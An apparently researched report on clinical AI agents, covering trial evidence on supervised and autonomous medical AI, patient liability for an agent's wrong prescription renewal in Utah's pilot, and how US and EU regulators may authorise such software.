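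Later research has measured whether AI gets more patients tested. Wolf and colleagues reported in Nature Communications in 2024 on a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had one within six months. Of the 25 patients the AI referred, 16 saw a specialist. The trial did not measure vision, but a less accurate test may well prevent more blindness if many more people take it.

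In the English NHS, a program called DERM assesses suspicious skin lesions from photographs taken through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. Some hospitals let it discharge patients with benign-looking lesions without a dermatologist's review. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM in 2025 for three years only, while hospitals collect more evidence. Missed cancers are harder to count than missed diagnoses in the eye trial, because surgeons do not usually remove a lesion that the software has classified as benign. The hospital may learn of a mistake only if the patient comes back.

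Other software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues tested one such program, ChestLink, on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and published the results in Radiology in 2023. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. A hospital using it could therefore have spared radiologists about 8% of its X-rays, but the program would have reported ten abnormal images as normal, including one with a critical finding. The program's decisions did not affect these patients' care, so the study measured its accuracy but not its effect on patient outcomes.

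### What a conversation lacks

Image readers could be tested before they worked alone partly because their input varies little. A retinal camera produces much the same kind of picture in every clinic, and the software can reject one that is too blurred. A conversation has no equivalent check, because a patient's history can be clear and still leave out a hospital stay.

The task of IDx-DR and DERM is also fixed before the patient arrives. IDx-DR checks for one disease in people already known to have diabetes, and DERM assesses a mole that a clinician or the patient has already picked out. An agent that asks "What brings you in today?" has to find out what the patient needs help with. Two people in the AMIE study had booked appointments for one complaint but said during the chat that they wanted to talk about something else. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, both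 of which were meant to be excluded from the study.

Image readers' errors can be counted, at least in a trial where every patient also gets a more accurate test. But many ordinary complaints never receive a definite diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 AMIE cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, often because the patient got better. Triage is even harder to score, since two good clinicians may disagree about whether someone should be seen today or tomorrow.

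An agent can recover some of these advantages if its task is narrow. Utah's acne pilot, for example, fixes the condition and the list of treatments in advance. Another approach is to use a language model for the conversation and older software for the decision. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a triage tool from the company Infermedica, one with a set questionnaire and one with a conversational language model. Both pass their information to the same probability-based program. The program's question and possible answers are fixed, and engineers can test it thoroughly. But the language model still has to turn "my chest feels funny" into one of the program's symptoms, and a mistake there affects everything the program does next.

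Agents also change more easily. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chatbot had become slow. They expected minimal loss of performance and may have been right, but as a result each version spoke to only about 50 patients.

### From supervised to unsupervised use

The AMIE results are good evidence that the chatbot was safe under the study's conditions. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but whether they were unnecessary also depends on any lesser interventions they made and on what they could not see.

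Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 2% of its conversations, and a supervisor corrects 90% of those errors in time. Two patients in 1,000 would then be exposed to harm, compared with 20 without the supervisor. In a study of 100 supervised patients, there would be about an 82% chance that no one was exposed to harm, even though removing the supervisor would expose ten times as many patients. Researchers can therefore learn little about the agent from an absence of harm under supervision unless they also record how often the supervisor stepped in.

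Brodeur and colleagues recorded the supervisor's stops and remarks, which makes their study more informative than a count of injuries alone. The supervisor stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The three remarks are compatible with a rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Two of them concerned emergencies, where an unsupervised agent most needs to be right. Neither patient seems to have been in danger, but without the supervisor the first would have missed the extra check and the second the clearer warning.

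The supervisor saw only the chat, so both the supervisor and AMIE would probably have missed anything the patient left out. A doctor with the health record could have noticed the omission at the appointment a few days later. An unsupervised service would remove both people, and the study does not show how much each contributed. Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged attempts to mislead the chatbot.

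Penda's results give a rough idea of what the clinician added. Physicians judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts in the trial to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician can ignore a bad alert, but an agent working alone would act on it. In the earlier study, physician raters also found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, meaning it approved. GPT-4o is now an old model and the raters were strict, so newer systems would probably do better, but nobody has repeated the measurement with one at Penda.

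The JAMA essay discussed above supports the opposite conclusion, since a supervisor may also overrule good advice. Penda's clinicians often disregarded alerts that experts thought were sound. The only way to find out which conclusion is right is to measure the agent's decisions separately from the clinician's.

Penda's silent mode is a model for testing a triage agent. The software ran in the background for clinicians who could not see it, so researchers could compare its alerts with what the clinicians did. A triage agent could likewise record its decision before a nurse makes hers, with only the nurse's decision taking effect. Researchers could then follow every patient, including those the agent would have sent home. Even if they found no serious harm attributable to the agent's choices, they would need about 3,000 patients, including some real emergencies, to rule out a rate above one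 in 1,000. Brodeur and colleagues also want further studies, with patients whom nobody has triaged in advance, before agents assess anyone autonomously.

### The field studies compared

Both language-model studies that compared patients' health outcomes come from Penda, where a clinician made every decision. None of the language-model studies below reports health outcomes for patients whose diagnosis or triage took effect without a clinician. Almost all the evidence on unsupervised AI comes from software that reads images.

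| Study | Oversight level | Comparison | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues: Nairobi, almost 40,000 visits | Clinician decides, AI checks | Clinicians without the tool | No significant difference in how many felt better |
| Agweyu and colleagues: Kenya, 9,691 patients | Clinician decides, AI checks | Clinicians without the tool, randomised | No significant difference in treatment failure |
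| Brodeur and colleagues: Boston, 100 patients | Live supervision, then a doctor's appointment | No group without AMIE | No safety stops; effect on health not measured |
| *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*: China, 2,069 patients | Specialist sees every patient | No chatbot, randomised | Shorter visits and easier communication; health not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, in Cheng: emergency triage | Nurse decides with AI advice | Triage without the tool | Better recognition of critical illness, faster flow |
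| Cotte and colleagues, in Cheng: symptom checker | Patient can act on the advice directly | Patients' intentions beforehand | More appropriate use of care |
| Abràmoff and colleagues: US eye screening, 819 patients | No clinician reads the images | Expert reading centre | About 87% of disease detected; vision not measured |
| Wolf and colleagues: US eye screening, 164 young people | No clinician reads the images | Referral to an eye doctor, randomised | 100% examined, against 22%; vision not measured |
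| DERM: NHS skin lesions | None for some lesions classed as benign | Dermatologist's assessment | Hospitals still collecting evidence |
| Plesner and colleagues: Danish chest X-rays, 1,529 patients | Tested on past images, with no effect on care | Radiologists' reading | Ten of 1,100 abnormal images missed; health not measured |

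## Who is liable when an agent harms a patient

Suppose the agent renews apixaban for the woman with the recent ulcer, and ten days later she bleeds again and spends a week in intensive care. She cannot sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. She has to show that a person or organisation is responsible for what the agent did, under rules that courts developed for doctors, hospitals and manufacturers. Those rules vary between countries and between American states, and the outline below mainly covers American law.

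### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show four things: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach injured her, and the injury led to losses the law compensates. A doctor clearly owes a duty to a patient he treats. Courts decide whether he breached it by applying the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. A bad outcome alone does not prove a breach, and another doctor normally has to testify about what a competent clinician would have done.

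Nobody has settled the standard of care for an agent. A court could compare the renewal with what a competent physician would have done, with what other agents do, or with the steps the company promised to follow. Even the comparison with physicians is uncertain, because a physician who had read the hospital record would have hesitated, while one working through a queue of refill requests might have signed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the pilot by arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions after only a limited look at recent tests. A company's lawyers could use that argument as evidence of ordinary care.

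Clinicians may also be held to a higher standard. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible when AI only assists, and some argue that doctors could eventually be negligent for not using an accurate tool. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that doctors may soon have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. By the same reasoning, the hospital team that treated the ulcer should perhaps have asked the woman how she renews her tablets.

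Causation may be the hardest part of her case. She must show that proper care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the second bleed. This is fairly easy if the instruction in her discharge letter was to stop apixaban until a follow-up appointment. But doctors often restart blood thinners within weeks of a bleed, because the risk of a stroke remains. If the instruction was to restart, a careful physician might have renewed the drug too.

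Even a clear mistake may not be enough for the patient to win her case. Suppose six in 100 patients like her bleed again if they keep taking the drug, and four in 100 if they pause it. Pausing would prevent two of the six bleeds, so the chance that the renewal caused any one of them is about a third. She would lose, because the renewal probably caused her bleed only if it more than doubled her risk. Some states soften this rule by letting patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome.

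### Employers, hospitals and manufacturers

An employer is generally liable for the negligence of its staff at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This helps patients because a hospital usually has more money to pay compensation than a nurse does. The rule does not normally cover independent contractors, although courts make exceptions, for instance when a patient reasonably took the contractor for a member of staff. The rule also requires a negligent person, and if an agent makes a mistake alone, there may be no negligent employee. A court could treat the agent as if it were an employee, but that would be a new step.

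A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying unsafe equipment, appointing incompetent staff or failing to supervise them. This type of claim is better suited to cases involving agents, because the patient can criticise decisions that people made and does not have to explain how a language model works. If a clinic gave one doctor two hours to approve 400 renewals, the patient can argue that no competent clinic would have arranged the work that way, though she would need the clinic's internal documents to prove it.

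Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The defect may be in how the manufacturer made one item, in the design, or in the warnings. In many states, a patient who claims a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

That is difficult with a language model. A single wrong answer does not show that the design is defective, because every agent and doctor makes some mistakes. Her experts might have to run hundreds of similar cases through the same version of the software, which the company may have replaced by then. The apixaban case is easier than most because the alternatives are simple. The agent could have asked specifically about nights in hospital, or retrieved her record. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to retrieve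 records, which is decent evidence that retrieving them was feasible.

Another question is whether software is a product, since courts have traditionally treated goods and services differently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about defective design. Etkin and Joralemon note that the court classified it this way despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so other courts are free to disagree.

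A clinician's involvement can protect the manufacturer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that gives the prescribing doctor adequate warnings has usually met its duty to the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass the warnings on. Etkin and Joralemon think the same rule may protect developers of AI systems that advise doctors, but not developers of systems that advise patients directly. They leave Utah's renewals aside as a separate case, but by their reasoning Doctronic should find it harder to rely on this protection as physicians stop reviewing renewals.

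### The apixaban claim in three versions

The woman's injury is the same in every version below, but her best claim is different.

| | A clinician approved it | A clinician sampled it later | No clinician saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | The physician, the medical practice, the company | The company, the practice, the reviewer if her case was in the sample | The company, the practice, the named prescriber, perhaps the pharmacy |
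| Theory of the claim | Malpractice, with the practice answering for the physician | Negligent choice of how much to review, or failure to act on earlier findings | Defective design, inadequate warnings, negligent deployment |
| Evidence needed | What the physician saw, for how long, and what a competent one would have checked | The sampling rule, earlier results, and the dates of review and bleed | The agent's logs, tests of the same version, a safer alternative |
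| Main defence | The physician acted reasonably on the information available | Sampling was reasonable, or came too late to prevent the bleed | The agent followed the agreed steps and the patient gave a wrong answer |

If a physician approved the renewal, this is close to an ordinary malpractice case. The physician will reply that the summary mentioned no bleed and that the patient had denied being in hospital. The strength of that defense depends on what the physician could see from the review screen. If the discharge letter was one click away, an expert could say that a competent doctor would have opened it before renewing a blood thinner. If the physician had no access to the letter, the patient has a better case against whoever designed the review.

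Her own answer could reduce her damages, because Utah juries divide fault by percentage and each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose her losses are $500,000, and the jury puts 40% of the fault on the physician, 40% on the company and 20% on her. The physician and the company would owe $200,000 each, and if the company had no money, the physician would not have to pay the company's share. If the jury put half of the fault on her, she would get nothing. She could argue that many patients would not think two nights on a ward were a hospital stay worth mentioning, and that the company should have planned for this.

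Sampling changes the claim against the reviewer, who may never have seen the patient's case. With a 5–10% monthly sample, the chance that it was included is at most one in ten. Even if it was, the review may have come too late, because she bled after ten days. A reviewer can be liable only for harm that a prompt response would have prevented.

The earlier samples could be more useful to her. If the company had found four renewals soon after hospital bleeds in those samples and left the agent's questions unchanged, she could show that it knew of the danger. This gives companies an incentive to review fewer cases, since reviews can produce evidence against them, but failing to monitor a risky service can itself be negligent.

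If no clinician saw the renewal, the company that runs the agent is the obvious defendant. It will probably argue that the agent followed the steps in its agreement with the state. Compliance is relevant evidence of care, but the agreement does not make it a complete defence. The pharmacist is less likely to be sued, but the renewal was labelled as the work of an AI, and an alert pharmacist might have asked why the patient had just started an acid-suppressing drug.

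A patient would have difficulty suing the state because governments have broad protection against lawsuits. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires it to hold the Office and the licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot.

Federal law may help a patient harmed by a renewal in Utah's AI prescription pilot, because breaking a safety law is often evidence of negligence. According to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions*, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen question whether the pilot is lawful in a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One issue they raise is misbranding, the offence of dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription from a licensed practitioner, which a state cannot waive. But Doctronic's renewals carry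 a physician's name, so a court would first have to decide whether that makes them valid prescriptions.

### The chain of responsibility in Utah

When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can identify the clinician and their licence, medical board and insurer. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi contrasted this with automated renewal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their article, an automated renewal spreads responsibility over five parties: the agent's developer, a physician the developer hired to check an earlier batch of renewals, the pharmacy, the state agency, and the patient, who accepted the terms of service. Each can blame another. For example, the developer can say that a physician validated the agent's work, and the physician can say that the batch did not include this patient.

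Jaiswal and colleagues also reported that the terms of service excluded any physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Mello had noted in March, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, that the terms disclaimed liability for the system. Doctronic (2024) had already denied a physician–patient relationship in the terms for its original chatbot, long before the Utah pilot.

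Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service* in late November 2026, however, a physician–patient relationship existed between the patient and the physician of record, and each Utah renewal was the practice of medicine by that physician, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". A version from June already had much the same clause, so Jaiswal and colleagues may have been describing an even earlier one.

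This is an improvement for patients, because it gives the woman a named doctor who owed her a duty and makes it hard for that doctor to claim that she was never their patient. But the doctor may be responsible for a renewal that only software has examined. The state has promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but that promise does not protect them from lawsuits.

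Three features of the current terms could still limit what she recovers:

- **A cap.** For Utah renewals, the company's total liability cannot exceed the limits of the relevant insurance. The terms do not give the amount. They also exclude punitive and "consequential" damages as far as the law allows.
- **Arbitration.** She must first try to settle the dispute informally, allowing 30 days for a reply. After that, a single private arbitrator decides the claim, with no jury and no group action. Small claims can still go to court.
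- **A deadline for opting out.** She can refuse arbitration by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. If she signed up on the day of the renewal, she would have 20 days left when she bled, and would spend seven of them in intensive care.

Some of the terms are less harsh. Claims about the company's free chatbot are capped at $200 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, but the cap does not apply to renewals. Patients have to cover the company's costs in a claim about a renewal only if they knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information or seriously broke the terms. The woman forgot or misunderstood, so she did not knowingly give false information.

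The agreement with the state preserves "any legally available remedy" for users whom the technology harms. This clause probably does not override the terms of service. It means that the agreement itself takes no rights away from patients, but it does not stop the company from asking them to give up some of those rights by contract. Utah has its own conditions for arbitration agreements between patients and healthcare providers, and a court might have to decide whether they apply here or whether federal arbitration law displaces them.

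She would also need records. Doctronic promised the state that it would log every decision point and make the log available for review, but it does not have to create a medical record and give it to the patient. In court, her lawyers could demand the log. Arbitrators usually allow less exchange of evidence, which matters when almost all the evidence is on the company's computers.

Insurance makes it more likely that the patient would be paid. Doctronic describes its policy as the first malpractice coverage of its kind for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* refers to "contractual malpractice coverage", but the signed agreement doesn't require insurance. The state would therefore need another way to make the company keep its policy.

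A cap at the policy limit is also riskier for patients of an agent than for patients of one doctor, because software can repeat a mistake. A policy that pays at most $3 million a year would probably be plenty for one bleed, but if the agent failed to ask the same question of 20 patients and all were injured, each would get an average of $150,000. The cap limits the company's liability but not the physician's, so badly injured patients would have a strong reason to sue the physician as well.

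### Does the approving clinician take too much of the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2024, Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could similarly become "liability sinks" for AI.

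In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a harmful AI recommendation "because I am the clinician of record", but did not know whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* proposes dividing responsibility according to control, so that clinicians would not be held responsible for the internal failures of systems they did not develop, deploy, control or audit.

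The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) worries about the same imbalance but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a letter supporting the Utah medical board's call for a suspension, it objected that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Yet it still wants every renewal to be attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances, because patients may otherwise struggle to find out who is responsible. A named clinician can lose their licence and usually has insurance, and the patient can make a complaint without understanding a chain of software suppliers.

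These positions are compatible if the clinician has real control. It is fair to hold a physician responsible for missing the bleed if they had the discharge letter, enough time to read it and the power to stop the renewal. But a physician with 18 seconds and a pharmacy summary can do little more than sign. Blaming that physician would be unfair, and it would not make the next patient safer, because the physician cannot change the agent's questions or the length of the queue.

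The patient still needs someone to sue. One solution is to let her sue the named clinician and make the company reimburse the clinician for losses caused by the agent or the review system. Companies could agree to this by contract now, and a doctor would be wise to ask for such a contract before becoming the prescriber of record for thousands of renewals.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

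According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, surveys suggest that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. Experiments give a better idea of how a doctor would fare in court because they change one fact at a time.

In a 2021 study in *The Journal of Nuclear Medicine*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient had been harmed. The physician had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either standard or unusual treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a physician who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a physician who rejected the advice. A physician who wants to avoid liability therefore has some reason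 to accept an AI's advice.

Bernstein and colleagues found a stronger effect in a study of 1,334 American adults, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and said whether they would side with the patient.

| | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
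| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. The mistake looked less excusable when the AI had made the correct finding, which is reasonable up to a point, since the radiologist had been warned. But patients don't sue when a doctor dismisses a false alarm. If a doctor dismisses 100 warnings and 99 of them are false, a court will hear only about the one that was correct. This could push clinicians to approve whatever the agent proposes, and so make automation bias worse.

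In the apixaban case, the agent recommended renewal and the physician agreed, a pattern that participants in both experiments judged less harshly. But the participants read short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and one against Doctronic might go to an arbitrator. The experiments also concerned doctors who made the final decision, so we can infer little from them about how a jury would treat a company whose agent acted alone. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites other work in which institutions received more blame when AI was involved in the harm.

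### Cases so far

No court appears to have decided a case about a clinical agent. Mello told Marketplace in June 2026 that the courts have not worked out the company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", and that there was little sign that such claims were coming. The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe, because few of them act without a clinician, injuries take time to become lawsuits, and a patient may not know that software renewed a prescription. Any claim that went to private arbitration would also leave less of a public record than a court case.

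The most similar lawsuits concern general chatbots. Besides *Garcia*, Etkin and Joralemon describe a wrongful-death claim filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 and a January 2026 lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, which alleges that some of Character.AI's chatbots presented themselves to minors as licensed mental health professionals. None of these chatbots was performing a task in a patient's care under an agreement with a health service or a state.

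Older medical software may be a better guide. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a family claimed that the design of a hospital's ordering software led staff to schedule a patient's monitoring for the wrong time after surgery, causing brain damage. A lower court dismissed the claim, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2022. So a software company may have to face a jury even when a clinician entered the order. But the family could point to a particular default setting on a screen, and the reason for a language model's mistake is usually harder to find.

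### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for European patients to bring some of these claims. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, though governments often miss such deadlines. Until a country passes the necessary law, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

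The directive settles the question *Garcia* left open, because it defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. A company can be liable for defects that arise from updates it controls or from what a system learns after release. Doctronic caps its liability by contract, but the directive does not let a company limit its liability toward an injured person this way.

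It also makes such claims easier to prove. If the woman lived in Europe and showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the company refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. The court could also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity made them excessively hard to prove and she had shown that they were likely. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

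This would help her more with proving the defect than with proving causation. If her own doctors would have restarted apixaban anyway, disclosure would not show that the renewal caused the bleed. The directive also does not cover the doctor's own negligence, which national law still governs. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

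The new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules unless the company later modifies it substantially. Because companies update agents often, lawyers will probably argue about which updates count as substantial.

### Four ways to pay for the harm

The simplest proposal is to make the developer liable. The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system described above, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has called on all developers of autonomous clinical AI to do the same. Developer liability puts the cost of a fault on the company that can fix it. A company that sells its product as autonomous also has little basis for arguing that a doctor should have checked the result.

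The maker of an eye camera can accept liability more easily, though, because it controls almost everything that affects the result. An agent may combine one company's language model with another's software and a hospital's records. If the hospital switched off the agent's access to discharge letters to save money, the developer could reasonably object to paying for the missed bleed.

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money for injured patients, even if a small company fails. Insurers might also charge less for an agent with a good safety record, which would reward careful companies. But an insurer pays only if its customer is liable, so the patient would still have to prove her case. Regulators would have to set the minimum coverage high enough to pay for an error that injures many people at once.

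No-fault compensation removes most of the burden of proof. New Zealand pays for injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring proof of negligence, and the United States pays for vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for injuries caused by agents could pay the woman once she had shown that the renewal probably caused the bleed. She would not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

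The levy would depend on how often agents cause harm, which nobody knows yet. If one renewal in 10,000 led to a payment of $100,000, it would have to be $10 per renewal, more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. At one in 100,000, it would be $1. A flat levy would also weaken the incentive to make agents safer, so the fund would need to charge more for agents with worse records.

Shared liability divides the loss among everyone who contributed to it. Utah already does this by percentage, but the patient must identify each party, prove its share and bear the share of any party that cannot pay. She would be better off if the developer, the practice and anyone else at fault were each liable for the whole amount and then settled their shares among themselves. They know who controlled the records, the questions and the review queue, which a patient who asked for more tablets does not.

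For an agent that acts without prior review, the most practical arrangement is probably to make the company that operates it liable to the patient for the full loss and require the company to insure that liability. The company could then recover part of the cost from a hospital or supplier that was also at fault. A no-fault fund would be more generous, but it would need new legislation and better data on injuries. A state could require the first arrangement now, as a condition of letting an agent act without a clinician's approval.

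## Who may authorise an agent to practise

A state can attach conditions to an agent only if it has the power to let the agent practise. In the United States, that power is split between the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell, and the states, which each decide who may practise medicine there. This division works well when the device is a pacemaker and the practitioner is a person, but an agent that renews apixaban prescriptions is a product sold for treating disease that also does a licensed prescriber's job.

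### A device and a practitioner

Federal law's definition of a device includes software intended to diagnose or treat disease. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, which is why Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah. One product can fall under both laws, so a cautious company would ask both federal and state regulators for permission.

A less cautious company can choose whether to describe its agent as practising medicine or as a tool. The Associated Press reports that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the company is already doing something the FDA regulates. Before a state medical board, a company could instead argue that its agent is only a tool and that the licensed physician named on the prescription is the one practising.

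Utah's waiver does not settle who may authorise an AI agent to practise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements cover only the state's professional rules, do not affect the FDA's jurisdiction, and do not license AI companies to practise. But Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". If Utah ends prior review by clinicians before the FDA acts, a prescription renewal could reach the pharmacy without a federal regulator having examined the software or a clinician having examined the case.

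### Software that the FDA leaves alone

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exemption. It replaced a version just over three weeks old. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The table's two right-hand columns are an interpretation, not an FDA ruling.

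| The software must | Renewal that a physician approves first | Renewal that goes straight to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals from tests or sensors | Probably met | Probably met |
| Work from medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries | Met | Met |
| Support a clinician's decision without replacing or directing it | Arguable | Not met |
| Let the clinician independently review the basis for the recommendation | Depends on the review screen | Not met |

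An agent's position under federal law can therefore change when a state removes prior review, even if the software stays the same.

The third criterion is arguable because software normally fails it by giving one specific instruction instead of a set of options. The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That policy may cover a routine renewal, but it doesn't cover the woman with the recent ulcer, whose doctor might pause apixaban, restart it or choose another drug.

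The fourth criterion, the independent review test, requires that a clinician be able to reach their own decision without relying primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how they built it and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends that the output show what is missing from the patient's data. This last recommendation is a good one, because a screen that read "hospital records: not checked" would alert the physician to the gap in the apixaban summary.

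Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may fall outside FDA oversight, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

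Prescription renewals are not usually urgent, but a doctor with two hours to approve 400 of them is under as much time pressure as one in an emergency department. The FDA's test covers what the developer intends the software to make possible, not how a clinic staffs its review queue, so software could pass the test and then be used in a clinic where nobody has time to review its output.

### Chatbots for patients

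The exemption applies only to advice for clinicians. The FDA treats software that advises patients or their caregivers as a device, although it may choose not to enforce its rules on low-risk products.

General chatbots have largely escaped regulation. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as something other than a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that a manufacturer's own claims about intended use are not enough to avoid regulation. That seems right for a product that will tell someone with an asthma attack how soon to see a doctor. But in September 2026, MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview.

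The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. In July 2026, it counted none of them as using generative AI, which produces new text or images, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that this had not changed. Doctronic's renewal agent therefore presumably had no FDA authorisation.

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the company bills it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The language model talks to the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model, only a "Conversation Service". It lists no clinical studies, and the evidence it describes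 is software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The FDA probably classifies the app by its dosing algorithm rather than its conversational feature.

Clinicians oversee UpDoc by setting each patient's starting dose, maximum dose, blood sugar target and rule for adjustments, rather than by reviewing each decision. The software then applies that plan to each new reading. This is a sensible way to use a language model, because the model never chooses the dose. The model can still cause harm if it records a spoken blood sugar reading incorrectly, because the algorithm would then calculate the dose from the wrong number.

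The FDA also lets patients use some generative AI products before it has authorised them. Its TEMPO pilot exempts participants from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA's advisers had discussed a similar idea in November 2025, a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that they made recommendations on evidence before release and monitoring afterwards.

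### The FDA's August 2026 proposals

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, describes how the agency might assess an agent. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

The central idea is a grid with two axes, which Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One axis has four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk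 than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice about whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rank.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function. This weakens the claim that only the states have authority over agents that prescribe, because the FDA evidently thinks such software can be a medical device.

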